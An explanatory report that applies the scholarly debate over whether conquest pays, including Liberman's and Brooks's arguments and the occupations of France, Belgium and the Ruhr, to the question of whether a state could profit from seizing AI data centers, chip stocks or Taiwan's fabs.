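# Whether seizing data centers and stocks of AI chips would pay as seizing land once did

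## What it means for conquest to pay, and what there is to capture

Conquest pays when a state that takes another's territory or assets by force gains more from holding them than it spends on taking and keeping them. For most of recorded history, the main prize was land. Coe and Markowitz write in *Crude Calculations* (2021) that conquest was commonplace for centuries and that its attractions shaped the character of international politics. Scholars still disagree about why conquest has declined and whether a conqueror could profit from a modern economy.

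That argument now extends to the hardware behind artificial intelligence. Training and running AI systems takes compute, meaning processing capacity or the hardware that supplies it. Most of this hardware consists of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation (also called GPUs, with Nvidia the best-known maker). Companies house them by the tens of thousands in data centers. In this report, a chip stock is an inventory of accelerators, installed or in storage, not shares in a chip company. Fabs are the factories that make chips, and the most debated ones are in Taiwan. Would a state that seized any of these profit as earlier conquerors profited from land?

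Military writers have begun to treat such a seizure as possible. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College note that most scenarios for an invasion of Taiwan center on the ports and on Taipei, the capital, in the north. New AI data centers are going up in the south, and Vogt and Kollars suggest that taking them, perhaps intact, could become a military task in its own right. They also think Russia might attack or seize AI data centers in Europe as part of a larger campaign. They are not reporting anyone's plans, and they do not estimate what the captor would earn.

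### Why realists care whether conquest pays

Realism is the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their pursuit of power and how power is distributed among them. It usually starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states can enforce agreements. A state under attack can rely only on its own strength and whatever help its allies choose to give, so it has reason to watch what its neighbors acquire.

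Realists disagree about what motivates states. In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera separates an older group, including Hans Morgenthau, which traces the drive for power to human nature, from a later one around Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, which holds that states seek security because anarchy leaves them exposed. On either view, a conquered province matters for what it adds to the conqueror's strength in the next contest. If gains add up, each victory makes the next easier, so states defend what they have more fiercely, seize more for themselves and resist everyone else's gains. If gains do not add up, a state can relax, because losing one dispute does not hurt its chances in the next. Van Evera's examples of the dangerous case, in which gains add up, are Germany and Japan in the 1930s. Each believed that an enemy blockade could strangle its economy and sought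 an empire that would make it self-sufficient.

Stephen Brooks (1999) explains in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that an expansionist state has more reason to attack when conquest pays. Peace then depends more on other restraints, namely military deterrence, the willingness of other states to band together against an aggressor, and the high cost of modern war.

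Governments' beliefs about what they would gain from conquest matter as much as the actual gains. Van Evera reads the historical record as showing that states have overestimated the value of conquerable resources more often than not, and have fought avoidable wars as a result. A government that overestimated the value of data centers could likewise start a war to seize them.

### The balance sheet

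The gains and losses fit on one line:

*Net gain = extraction − occupation − war − sanctions − lost trade*

Extraction is the part of a captured economy's output that the conqueror can take for its own use. It is always less than the whole, since the inhabitants have to eat and the machines need repair. The cost of occupation covers the garrison, the police and the administrators. The war kills people, destroys equipment and may wreck some of the prize. Sanctions are the penalties that other states impose afterward, and lost trade is the business that the conqueror used to do with the victim and with anyone who now refuses to deal with it. All of these costs include opportunity cost, which is what the people and capital used for conquest would have produced otherwise. For Coe and Markowitz, this is one of the ways a conqueror's own productivity affects the net gain, because a more productive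 economy gives up more when it sends people and money to war.

The best-known test of whether conquest pays, Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), covers only the first two terms. Liberman examined twentieth-century occupations of industrial societies and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit such societies. He left out the costs of fighting and of sanctions by outside states, as well as two possible benefits, neutralizing a hostile neighbor and gaining militarily useful ground. Brooks defends this narrow scope because other scholars had already studied the omitted items at length, and the open question was whether occupation alone turned a profit. Liberman readily grants that conquest typically loses money once the cost of seizing territory and the reaction of rival states are counted.

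Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, complained in a Times Higher Education review, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), that defining profit so narrowly is misleading. He quoted Liberman's own concession that the costs other states impose make most expansion "dangerous and unprofitable". Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914, one of Liberman's examples, brought Britain into the war against Germany. The two positions are compatible, because an occupation can pay even if the decision to start the war is a heavy loss. Anyone who applies Liberman's finding to data centers has to say whether they are judging the occupation or the decision to go to war.

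### Cumulativity

Van Evera calls the way gains add up cumulativity. The idea comes from Robert Dahl, a political scientist who studied power inside countries. In a society of landlords and landless workers, land brings political power because landlords can threaten eviction, and that power in turn protects their land. Van Evera applies the idea to states, calling a resource cumulative if holding it helps a state protect or acquire other resources. How cumulative it is depends on how useful it is for that purpose and on the cost of extracting it, including policing and administration. Extracting Kuwait's oil would take a conqueror less policing than extracting Vietnam's farm surplus. If the cost exceeds the usefulness, cumulativity is negative and the conquest drains the conqueror's resources.

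Liberman's measure, cumulativity, is the share of output a state mobilizes for its own purposes in captured territory divided by the share it mobilizes at home. For example, if a state mobilizes 30 percent of output at home and 15 percent in captured territory, cumulativity is 50 percent. At 100 percent, a captured factory would serve the conqueror as well as the same factory at home. Van Evera reports that Nazi Germany drew about 33 percent of prewar national product, net of occupation costs, from its main conquests in central and western Europe, while it mobilized about 52 percent of its own. Those figures give a cumulativity of a little over 60 percent.

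A conquest with a respectable ratio can still be a loss once the war and its wider economic effects are counted. Suppose the captured territory in the invented example produces 200 units a year. The conqueror diverts 30 and spends 8 on the occupation, which leaves 22, so in Liberman's sense conquest has paid. If the war cost 150 units, and sanctions and lost trade cost 10 a year, the yearly surplus drops to 12 and the conqueror has to hold the territory for twelve and a half years to recover the cost of the war. Whether the conquest is profitable overall then depends largely on whether what was captured still yields anything in the thirteenth year.

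Van Evera also defines a "transfer discount", the gap between the power a resource gives its present owner and the power it would give a conqueror. The discount grows with the conquered people's will and capacity to resist, with clumsy policing, and with the amount of local cooperation that extraction requires. The need for cooperation will matter a good deal for data centers because they are so intricate. A conqueror who faces a large discount may still gain power relative to its enemy, but only because the enemy has lost the resource.

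A resource's cumulativity can also change over time. Timber for masts and pitch for sealing hulls were strategic goods in the age of sail, but coal and coaling stations replaced them when navies turned to steam. Uranium ore had no effect on the balance of power before nuclear weapons. Accelerators could in principle become worth fighting over too, depending on what sort of asset they are.

### Why land was the model prize

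Farmland suits a conqueror well. Its owner cannot ship it abroad as the army approaches, and whoever controls the ground controls the asset. Brooks, drawing on the work of Richard Rosecrance, contrasts this with economies built on skill, whose most valuable people may be able to flee. Land also yields every year, so a retreating army can burn the current crop but most of the land's value lies in future harvests. And the conqueror already has the skills to work the land, because its own people farm too. It can tax the existing farmers or bring in settlers.

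Land still appealed to conquerors well into the industrial age. Van Evera cites Hitler's remark in August 1939 that Germany needed Ukraine so that its enemies could not starve it out as in the previous war. But land was less valuable to a conqueror by then because nationalism had made conquered populations harder to police. In Van Evera's account, this reduced the cumulativity of farmland, or how much holding it helps a state gain or protect other resources, unless conqueror and conquered shared a nationality.

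### What a data center contains

A data center, or at least its shell, also stays put. It looks like a plain warehouse from outside. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe long halls of server racks inside, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. A rack of AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional servers, and some of the larger sites use up to five million gallons of water a day. Electricity, water and data all come from outside. Backup generators cover interruptions in the power supply, but an army that seizes the building does not automatically gain the power plant or the cables.

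The parts differ greatly in what a captor could do with them:

| Part | What it does | What can happen to it in a capture |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Carry out the calculations | The captor can unplug them and truck them away |
| Networking | Links thousands of accelerators so that they work on one task | Movable, though a captor must rebuild the layout elsewhere |
| Power and cooling | Feeds the racks and removes their heat | Bulky and slow to move; depends on outside electricity and water |
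| Building | Houses the equipment | Stays where it is |
| Software | Runs the chips and divides up the work | The owner can copy it, and can erase it before the captor arrives |
| Data | Training material and customers' files | The owner can copy, move or erase it |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model | The owner can copy, move or erase them; a captor who finds a readable set can copy them too |
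| Staff | Operate and repair everything else | Can leave, unless the captor closes the borders in time |

The accelerators are the closest thing here to traditional loot, and armies have made good use of captured equipment before. By Van Evera's count, three of the ten German armored divisions that led the conquest of France in 1940 were equipped with vehicles taken from Czechoslovakia. But unlike a tank, which needs a crew and fuel, an accelerator needs a hall with power, cooling and networking. A captor without spare halls at home would have to run the chips where they were captured or leave them idle.

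Chips in storage are easier to take than installed ones, since nobody has to dismantle anything. Builders usually install AI chips at the end of construction, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data center economics for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. But chips could pile up in warehouses if buyers commit to fixed delivery dates and the power supply is late.

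Unlike land or loot, model weights can be copied, so an owner with a backup in another country loses exclusive possession when a captor takes them but keeps the model. With some warning, the owner can also erase the local copy and leave the captor with only the hardware. A thief may also be able to copy the weights over a network, without an invasion.

### How much there is

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They forecast spending between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. In February, Fortune (2026) had put their plans at a little over $630 billion. Not all of this buys compute. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter. Phillips-Robins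 and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers worldwide this year.

Most of the money goes into the parts that wear out first. According to Fitzgerald, Google told investors that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally has a useful life of six years. The other 35 percent went to data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. These are accounting lives, and a chip's earning power may fall faster or slower. Even so, six years is less than half the twelve and a half years that the hypothetical conquest above needed to repay the cost of its war.

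No single conqueror could seize more than a fraction of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent. Nobody is in a position to occupy the United States, a nuclear-armed great power, so an invader might plausibly take only a site or a cluster of sites in a smaller country. The same researchers value a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States at roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life, with revenue of nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was about twice that size by December 2025, with an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips. The $10 billion is what the hypothetical center is worth to an owner with trained staff, a steady power supply and customers who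 pay for its computing time.

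## The view that a ruthless conqueror can profit from an industrial economy

An occupier would probably get less than $10 billion out of such a center, because the staff, the power company and the customers might all refuse to cooperate. Political scientists have long argued about the same problem in occupied factories and mines, and many assumed that it made conquest unprofitable. Liberman disagreed in *The Spoils of Conquest* (1993) and expanded the argument in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). Brooks calls the book the key work on the subject but disputes its evidence.

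### The quagmire view

Liberman calls the older opinion the "quagmire" view. It holds that modern nationalism makes occupation a net loss, because the conqueror has to pay for troops and police to put down uprisings, and has less to take when people strike, sabotage equipment and work slowly. Brooks traces the view to Robert Gilpin, Klaus Knorr and Richard Rosecrance, among others, and thinks that many scholars accepted it without much study.

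In the earlier example, a territory produces 200 units a year, and the conqueror diverts 30 of them and spends 8 on the occupation. If strikes cut output to 120 and the cost of the occupation triples, the same 15 percent share brings in 18 units, the occupation costs 24, and the conqueror loses 6 a year before counting the cost of the war.

Some later research supports the same conclusion. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that they failed more often than they succeeded. An occupation usually needs a long time to work, but a long stay provokes a nationalist reaction. However, Edelstein judges success by whether the occupier secured its interests at a reasonable cost, not by how much income it drew. The study also includes only occupiers who meant to leave, which excludes Germany in wartime France and the Soviet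 Union in Eastern Europe, both central to Liberman's argument. *Victory without peace*, an article on how wars end, argues that a conqueror in a conventional war cannot expect to win over the defeated population. That is compatible with Liberman's argument, which does not require the occupier to be popular.

### How coercion produces income

Hardly anyone disputes Liberman's starting point that a rich country has more to take than a poor one. The dispute is over whether a conqueror can extract that wealth. As Brooks summarizes the argument, popular resistance in modern societies falls as the occupier becomes more ruthless.

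Modern economies make people easier to coerce. A peasant who defies an occupier can live off the land for a while, but factory workers and office clerks depend on wages and shops for food. An occupier who controls payrolls and supplies can therefore make them choose between working and going hungry. Liberman calls these "work or starve" tactics and expects them to be more effective the further a society has moved from farming.

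Repression also gets cheaper. Better transport and communications help the police find and punish resistance quickly. Van Evera had argued that an occupier would have to ban personal computers and photocopiers because they spread subversive ideas, and would wreck a modern economy by doing so. Liberman replied that most information technology helps the police more than the dissidents, giving as examples bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerized data banks. (He conceded the photocopiers.)

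The conqueror then needs local officials and business owners to run the government and the economy. They have much to lose, and many will decide that collaborating is better for the country than letting foreign soldiers take what they want. Once they cooperate, the conqueror can leave most of the governing to them.

According to the Times Higher Education review, Liberman estimates that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally, and he considers this estimate conservative. He found that conquest failed to pay when the occupier lacked the will to coerce, put geopolitical aims ahead of income, took a territory too undeveloped to yield much, or left before its investments paid off.

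### What France paid

France under German occupation is the best-documented case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reconstructs how the money moved. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany left a French government in place at Vichy and charged it for the cost of the occupation. The first demand was 20 million Reichsmarks a day, or 400 million francs, at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by 50 percent or more. This was far more than the garrison cost, and at first more than the Germans could spend. They used the money to buy French goods, and Arnoult, a French finance official, later remarked that they had always paid properly, with money they had stolen from the French.

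The daily charge fell to 300 million francs in May 1941 and rose to 500 million after German troops entered the unoccupied zone, according to Oosterlinck (2023). The yearly totals were as follows:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
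| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9 |

After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total payments at 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. The yearly shares are probably somewhat too high, because the official GDP figures miss a large black market. But the payments exclude looting, which the historian Alan Milward valued at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, about a third of it military equipment. For comparison, the realistic part of Germany's reparations bill after the First World War was 83 percent of one year's GDP, and Germany defaulted on it.

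Vichy kept control of economic policy and decided how to raise the money for Germany. It got 30 percent from taxes, 36 percent from borrowing and the rest by creating money. According to the economists, most of the French political class thought cooperation served the country's long-term interest, and this kept the cost of extraction low.

*Currying Maximum Favor*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that French leaders in 1941 gave Germany far more money and manpower than the armistice required, because they expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in a Europe run by Germany. This suggests that collaborators work harder for an occupier who looks likely to win and stay.

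*How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay* (2008), a later version of the economists' study, concluded that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). French living standards fell. In the economists' model, the payments were equivalent to a 16 percent cut in consumption lasting twenty years, and the French economy shrank during the war. Liberman attributed the decline in occupied Western Europe to a shortage of raw materials rather than resistance.

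How much this helped Germany depends on the measure used. Milward estimated that the occupied countries supplied revenue equal to 40 percent of what Germany raised from its own taxes, and that 42 percent of this came from France, which is about 17 percent of German tax revenue. Davie (2019), in *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy*, estimates that occupied Europe added 10 to 15 percent to total German output in any one war year. The historian Götz Aly claimed that plunder, including the plunder of Jews in Germany and Austria, paid for 70 percent of Hitler's wars, but Tooze, in *Chartbook 186 Solicitous dictatorship*, doubts it. Even the lower estimates are hard to reconcile with the quagmire view.

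The comparison with Eastern Europe also supports Liberman's argument. In a passage that the Times Higher Education review quotes, he notes that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did. Western economies were more productive, and most West Europeans seemed willing to go on collaborating indefinitely.

### Where coercion worked badly

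Germany did worse in Belgium in the First World War. The occupiers raised taxes from 354 million francs a year to 480 million, which even many German administrators thought too high. A large part of Belgian industry stood idle because of shortages or in protest. The Germans kept unemployment high in the hope that Belgians would volunteer for jobs in Germany, but by 1916 only 11,000 had gone. Belgian industry did not return to its 1913 output until 1923, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians.

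Liberman concludes that conquest did not pay much in Belgium and blames a lack of ruthlessness. 1914-1918-online's *Occupation during the War (Belgium and France)* reports that the German army killed more than 6,000 civilians during the invasion of the two countries, so this is an odd description of it. He can answer that the relevant test is sustained pressure on the workforce, and that protests from neutral countries held Germany back. But the argument risks being circular if an occupier's ruthlessness is judged by how much money it extracted.

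The Ruhr is the other weak case. In January 1923, after Germany had missed its coal deliveries for the thirty-fourth time in thirty-six months, France and Belgium sent in troops and engineers to get the coal. The Germans responded with passive resistance, which their government financed. Liberman counts this first phase as a failure. But the historian Marks (1978), in *The Myths of Reparations*, finds that the occupation made a modest profit at first and a very considerable one after Germany gave up passive resistance in September. Net receipts came to nearly 900 million gold marks, or roughly $225 million at the time.

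France could not keep the advantage. The franc was falling, and France needed American loans that the bankers J. P. Morgan had to approve. At a London conference in 1924, France had to give up the economic occupation of the Ruhr, and the last troops left in August 1925. The occupation had made money, but France lost the larger dispute over reparations.

In Belgium and the Ruhr, unlike in Vichy France, someone other than the occupier was supporting the population, and this may explain more than ruthlessness does. Herbert Hoover's relief commission brought food to the Belgians, and the German government paid for the resistance in the Ruhr until its currency collapsed. "Work or starve" is a weak threat when people can eat without working for the occupier.

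The two longest occupations in Liberman's study are the Japanese empire in East Asia, from 1910 to 1945, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. They bear on his claim that an occupier can also "farm" a modern society over decades instead of squeezing it quickly. He counts Japan's empire as profitable in itself, although its expansion into Southeast Asia led to a war with the United States that destroyed the empire. Whether the Soviet empire was profitable is much more contentious.

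### Brooks's objections

Brooks first objects to Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman's sample includes only conquerors that won the war and controlled the territory well enough to attempt extraction. This leaves out most countries that fought hard and kept fighting. Brooks gives the examples of Britain in the Second World War, Vietnam from 1946 to 1975 and Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989. Whatever made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to occupy, and a conquered Britain might have been much harder to control.

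This is a serious problem for any claim about modern societies in general. It matters less to a government choosing whom to attack, since conquerors tend to avoid hard targets. A sample of countries that fell quickly is roughly the right one for that government, as long as it can tell in advance which countries will fall quickly.

Brooks's second objection is that the Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, seems to have cost more than it brought in. RAND, an American research institute, estimated that the whole empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet gross national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that, or a little under 2 percent of national product. As late as 1988, a report that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, estimated the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year.

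Liberman answered that the Soviet Union took a great deal out of East Germany just after the war. He added that East European workers seldom went on strike, and that Moscow had to intervene on a large scale only three times in more than forty years. The subsidies were smaller than what the allies spent on their own armed forces, so by his reckoning the Soviet Union still made a net gain.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what to count as a cost or a return of occupation. The Soviet garrisons count as an occupation cost only to the extent that they were there to keep the East Europeans quiet rather than to face NATO. Brooks thinks the quiet may have depended on the troops, and perhaps on the subsidies too. It is also unclear whether the allied armies were a real return on the money. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Polish army had lived through martial law,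 so Moscow could hardly count on any of these countries' armies in a war with the West. Liberman himself wrote that his conclusions about this case were not definitive, because the archives were only just opening.

Brooks's argument is stronger, at least for the 1970s and 1980s. The Soviet case weakens Liberman's argument more than the failure in Belgium does, because the Soviet Union was willing to use force and stayed for decades. Liberman could still say that parts of Eastern Europe were too undeveloped to be a fair test. But the evidence that conquest pays is much stronger for a few years of wartime plunder than for a long occupation.

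### The argument applied to compute

On paper, a large data center is a better prize than an occupied country. The chips at OpenAI's Abilene site are all in one place, where a modest force could guard them, whereas the wealth that Germany took from France came from millions of households and thousands of firms. The chips also have many uses. A captured shipyard is mostly good for ships, but accelerators can run whatever models the captor brings, for military planning or for paying customers, so it need not matter much if the owner has erased its own model weights. The workforce is small for the value of the equipment, so the captor has few people to police. If popular resistance is what makes occupation unprofitable, compute ought to be an exception.

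If Liberman's figure of one half also applied to the Carnegie study's hypothetical data center, a captor would at first get about $100 million a month, which should pay for many guards.

But Liberman's half is a figure for people who kept working under threat, which makes the comparison with data centers difficult. When an accelerator fails, someone has to find the fault and replace the part, so threats can keep the machines running only if they work on the people who run them. Brooks makes a similar point about captured machinery in general, which may lose much of its use without the workers trained to operate it.

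The small staff is a weakness for the captor as well as a convenience. Germany could send French workers to German factories and still have most of the French workforce left. A captor who depends on a handful of network engineers would lose too much by shooting one as an example to the others. Supervision is also harder, because a guard can see whether a miner is loading coal, but not whether an engineer has set up a cluster badly on purpose. Liberman's explanation relies mainly on ruthlessness, which would be less effective here than it was in a coalfield.

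A captor who occupies the whole country might be able to rely on local elites to collaborate, which a captor who takes only the data center could not. Germany made money in occupied France by leaving the state intact and demanding payments from it. An occupier could similarly leave a data center's operator in charge and demand a share of the computing time. The local government could order the power company to keep supplying the site and the staff to keep coming to work. This scenario is the closest to Liberman's evidence, and it is more plausible than soldiers trying to run the data center themselves.

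Pressure on the owner would work best where the owner is local. Germany could put pressure on Vichy in many ways, not least through the million or so French prisoners of war it still held. If an American cloud company had a data center in an occupied country, its executives and most of its business would be out of the occupier's reach, and its own government would probably forbid it to cooperate. The company could also pay people not to work, as Germany did when the Ruhr was occupied in 1923. Germany ruined its currency by supporting a whole industrial region this way, but a data center has so few technicians that their employer could keep them all on full pay for years. It could not, however, protect those who were still there when the soldiers arrived.

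## The view that knowledge and dispersed production cannot be captured

Even a conqueror who could make every technician work might find little to take from an advanced economy. Around 1990, as the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe fell apart, several American scholars argued that wealth had shifted from land to people's skills and the information they exchange. It is less obvious how an army would hold an engineer's knowledge than how it would hold a coalfield.

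### Policing a country that lives on information

The economist Carl Kaysen made one version of the argument in his 1990 essay *Is War Obsolete?* As Brooks reads it, the people of a modern country control more of its wealth directly than they used to, and nationalism leads them to withhold it from an invader. Brooks objects that this just repeats the quagmire view, since it depends on people resisting, so Liberman's evidence from occupied Europe counts against it too. Van Evera (1990) argued in *Primed for Peace* that most of the changes Kaysen listed had taken several centuries, so they gave little reason to think the world much safer than in 1914 or 1939.

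Van Evera argues that policing an occupied country would wreck its economy, because the occupier would have to restrict things a high-technology economy needs, including computers, photocopiers, a free press, foreign publications and travel abroad. The conqueror could relax its control and lose the territory politically, or keep control and make the territory poor. Van Evera thinks industrial economies used to survive this treatment, as France and Czechoslovakia did when they kept up fairly high production under the Nazis, but that a modern economy would "wither in captivity". His main evidence is the Soviet Union, where growth slowed after 1970 and stalled in the 1980s, partly, he believes, because police controls had begun to hold back production. If he is right, industrial regions are no longer cumulative, and conquering one might even be a drain on the conqueror.

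Later evidence supports Liberman's reply that cameras and databases help the police more than the dissidents. According to CNAS (2020), a research institute in Washington, rulers can now use AI to automate the monitoring of their opponents, with methods that rival or improve on those of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. China has also built a large technology industry despite heavy censorship, which is evidence against Van Evera's argument. The comparison is imperfect because a government that censors its own citizens can still rely on their patriotism and career ambitions, while an occupier cannot. But censorship alone evidently does not ruin a modern economy, and it would do even less harm to a data center, because AI chips can run without access to foreign news.

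### Why an obedient population might not be enough

An occupier can use surveillance to find disloyal people, but not to make anyone inventive. Brooks builds his theory on this sort of problem. Even if Liberman is right and the conquered population does not resist, Brooks expects a knowledge economy to yield much less than a farming or industrial one.

Brooks puts little weight on Rosecrance's point that skilled people can flee, because a conqueror who strikes quickly and closes the borders will catch most of them. But conquerors can carry home less than they could when armies took grain and machinery. They can still take a few valuable people, as the Soviet Union took German scientists after the Second World War, but they cannot usefully move a whole skilled workforce, and captured machinery is worth less without one.

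Conquest could also drive away the investors who fund new products, since they must be willing to lose their money on an idea that fails. Brooks draws on Douglass North and Barry Weingast's study of how property rights developed in seventeenth-century England. They argued that people invest less when a ruler can take their property at will, and that investors believe a ruler's promises only when rules prevent the ruler from breaking them. The economist Mancur Olson thought foreign invaders were the least trustworthy rulers. He called them "roving bandits", because they seldom plan to stay long and no institution in the conquered country restrains them. A conqueror could invest its own money instead, but it would then have less to invest at home. It could also borrow abroad, but lenders would charge more interest if they did not trust it.

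Olson's label suits Germany in France better than it suits Japan in Korea. A conqueror that expects to stay for decades has some reason to leave investors alone, but it still has no good way to prove that it will.

Close supervision can itself reduce innovation. An occupier has to check that people are working and not making weapons for the resistance. Engineers' effort is harder to see than miners', a problem economists call hidden action, so the occupier has to watch engineers more closely. Brooks cites management research that found less innovation in companies with strong central control, and he expects the same of countries. He also quotes the political scientist Robert Bates, who argued that central direction tended to work when firms used a lot of machinery and little skill. Soviet growth rates compared well with those of capitalist countries in the mid-twentieth century, but central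 direction worked less and less well as production came to depend on skill.

The investment and supervision arguments both describe slow processes. An occupied country that stops innovating falls behind over a decade or two. An occupier who wanted four years of plunder, as Germany got from France, could ignore both processes. Brooks acknowledges that the harm would be greatest in the long run, so his theory and Liberman's evidence conflict less than they seem to.

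### Holding one link of a chain

Companies have also spread production over many countries. An invader who conquered a carmaking country used to get nearly everything it needed to keep making cars. Brooks points out that by the 1990s the engine, body panels, suspension and transmission might each come from a different country, and an invader would have to conquer all those countries to control the whole process. Foreign direct investment, the money companies put into businesses they control abroad, rose from about $60 billion a year in 1985 to an estimated $315 billion in 1995. American trade figures suggest that companies spread production most widely in machinery, computers, electronic components and transport equipment. These are also among the industries an expansionist state would most like to capture, because they are highly cumulative.

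Brooks agrees that a transmission factory would still be worth something by itself, but the conqueror would have to build plants for the other parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad. Earlier conquerors did not have these expenses.

The conqueror could instead sell the transmissions to the carmaker that used to buy them. If the carmaker had no other supplier, the conqueror could charge a high price for a while. But Brooks expects the carmaker to look for another supplier as fast as it can, because a counterattack might destroy the factory, the conqueror might confiscate property, the war may have wrecked roads and ports, and other governments may impose sanctions. If the carmaker owned the factory before the war, it will stop sending new technology there, and the factory will soon be out of date.

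Brooks doubts that a conqueror who seized a company's headquarters would keep receiving the profits from its foreign operations, which normally go there. Many companies have regional headquarters that could receive the money instead, and electronic transfers are quick. He quotes Rosecrance on the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, when the Iraqis ransacked the bank computers in Kuwait City and found that the cash had already been transferred out electronically.

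Kuwait also had assets that nobody could transfer electronically, including its oil fields and the central bank's gold, which Iraqi troops carried off. *Crude Calculations* criticizes existing theories of the decline of conquest on similar grounds, because they cannot explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth is easy to extract. Brooks limits his theory to the most advanced economies, so oil does not refute it. But the theory does not imply that every valuable asset in a rich country is safe from seizure. Troops could carry off a data center's accelerators as they did the gold, while its model weights, like the bank deposits, can be transferred electronically.

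Companies increasingly share research across borders too. One study that Brooks cites found that new alliances between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271.3 a year between 1984 and 1987. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. A conqueror who captured one partner would get only part of the technology, and the other partners would probably find a replacement. The conqueror's own companies might also have partners in the conquered country, and would suffer if the invasion destroyed those partners.

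Finally, a state may not need to conquer what its companies can buy. Brooks writes that the United States could easily conquer Canada, but that by 1989 a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were already subsidiaries of American companies. This is close to Rosecrance's idea of the trading state, which seeks wealth through commerce instead of territory. Buying works only if the owners and their governments are willing to sell. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China, so the argument is weak for the country people most often imagine seizing Taiwan's fabs.

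Brooks does not think any one of these arguments is decisive, and he had almost no cases to test them on. The Soviet empire became more of a burden as Eastern Europe developed, which fits the theory, but he concedes that these countries were too far behind the West for this to be a strong test.

### Who supplies AI compute

AI hardware is an extreme example of the dispersed production that Brooks described. No country makes a leading accelerator from start to finish. These are the main suppliers at each stage:

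| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are | What a conqueror who took only this stage would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | Mostly California; Nvidia also has large teams in Israel | A fab able to make the chips |
| Lithography (machines that print circuit patterns on silicon) | ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced type | The Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany and light sources from California | Those foreign parts, and fabs to use the machines |
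| Fabrication | TSMC, which makes nearly all leading accelerators | Mainly Taiwan, with a newer site in Arizona | Designs, lithography machines and their spare parts |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, the United States, Japan and Taiwan | Processors to attach the memory to |
| Assembly | TSMC, which joins processors and memory; Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which build servers | Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, among others | Chips to assemble |
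| Software | Nvidia, and open-source projects such as PyTorch | Mostly American, with copies all over the world | Updates to Nvidia's software |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba | The United States and China; Google also has a large laboratory in London | Accelerators, and researchers to build the next model |

Most finished accelerators are also located away from the places that produce them. South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it among the American allies that have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe, including any near ASML in the Netherlands, appear to have less combined computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle, Indiana. An invader who took South Korea or the Netherlands would therefore gain an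 essential part of the supply chain but very little compute.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They recommend that a coalition of democracies pool its power supply, capital and industrial strengths. They also note that some chokepoints, such as critical minerals, lie outside the democratic world. If they are right, a conqueror boycotted by most suppliers would need partners even more than the United States does.

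AI chips fit Brooks's theory badly in one respect. His main argument against the idea that a conqueror could sell what it had captured was that companies could usually replace a captured supplier. But nobody can quickly replace ASML or TSMC. A conqueror who held working TSMC fabs might be able to charge very high prices for their chips for years.

However, the other suppliers are just as hard to replace, and they could refuse to deal with the conqueror. The fabs need ASML's parts and service, and they need designs from companies such as Nvidia to make anything worth the price. If everyone refused, hardly anyone would get new accelerators. The conqueror would then be stronger only in the sense that its rivals had become weaker. It would have hurt its own companies as well if, like many electronics firms in China, they bought chips from Taiwan. (Experts dispute whether the fabs could run at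 all after an invasion.)

### A data center that is already running

A working data center is a better prize than any single stage of the supply chain because its accelerators are the finished product of all the hardware stages. The captor does not need ASML's help to use chips that TSMC has already made, or investors to fund equipment that the owner has already paid for.

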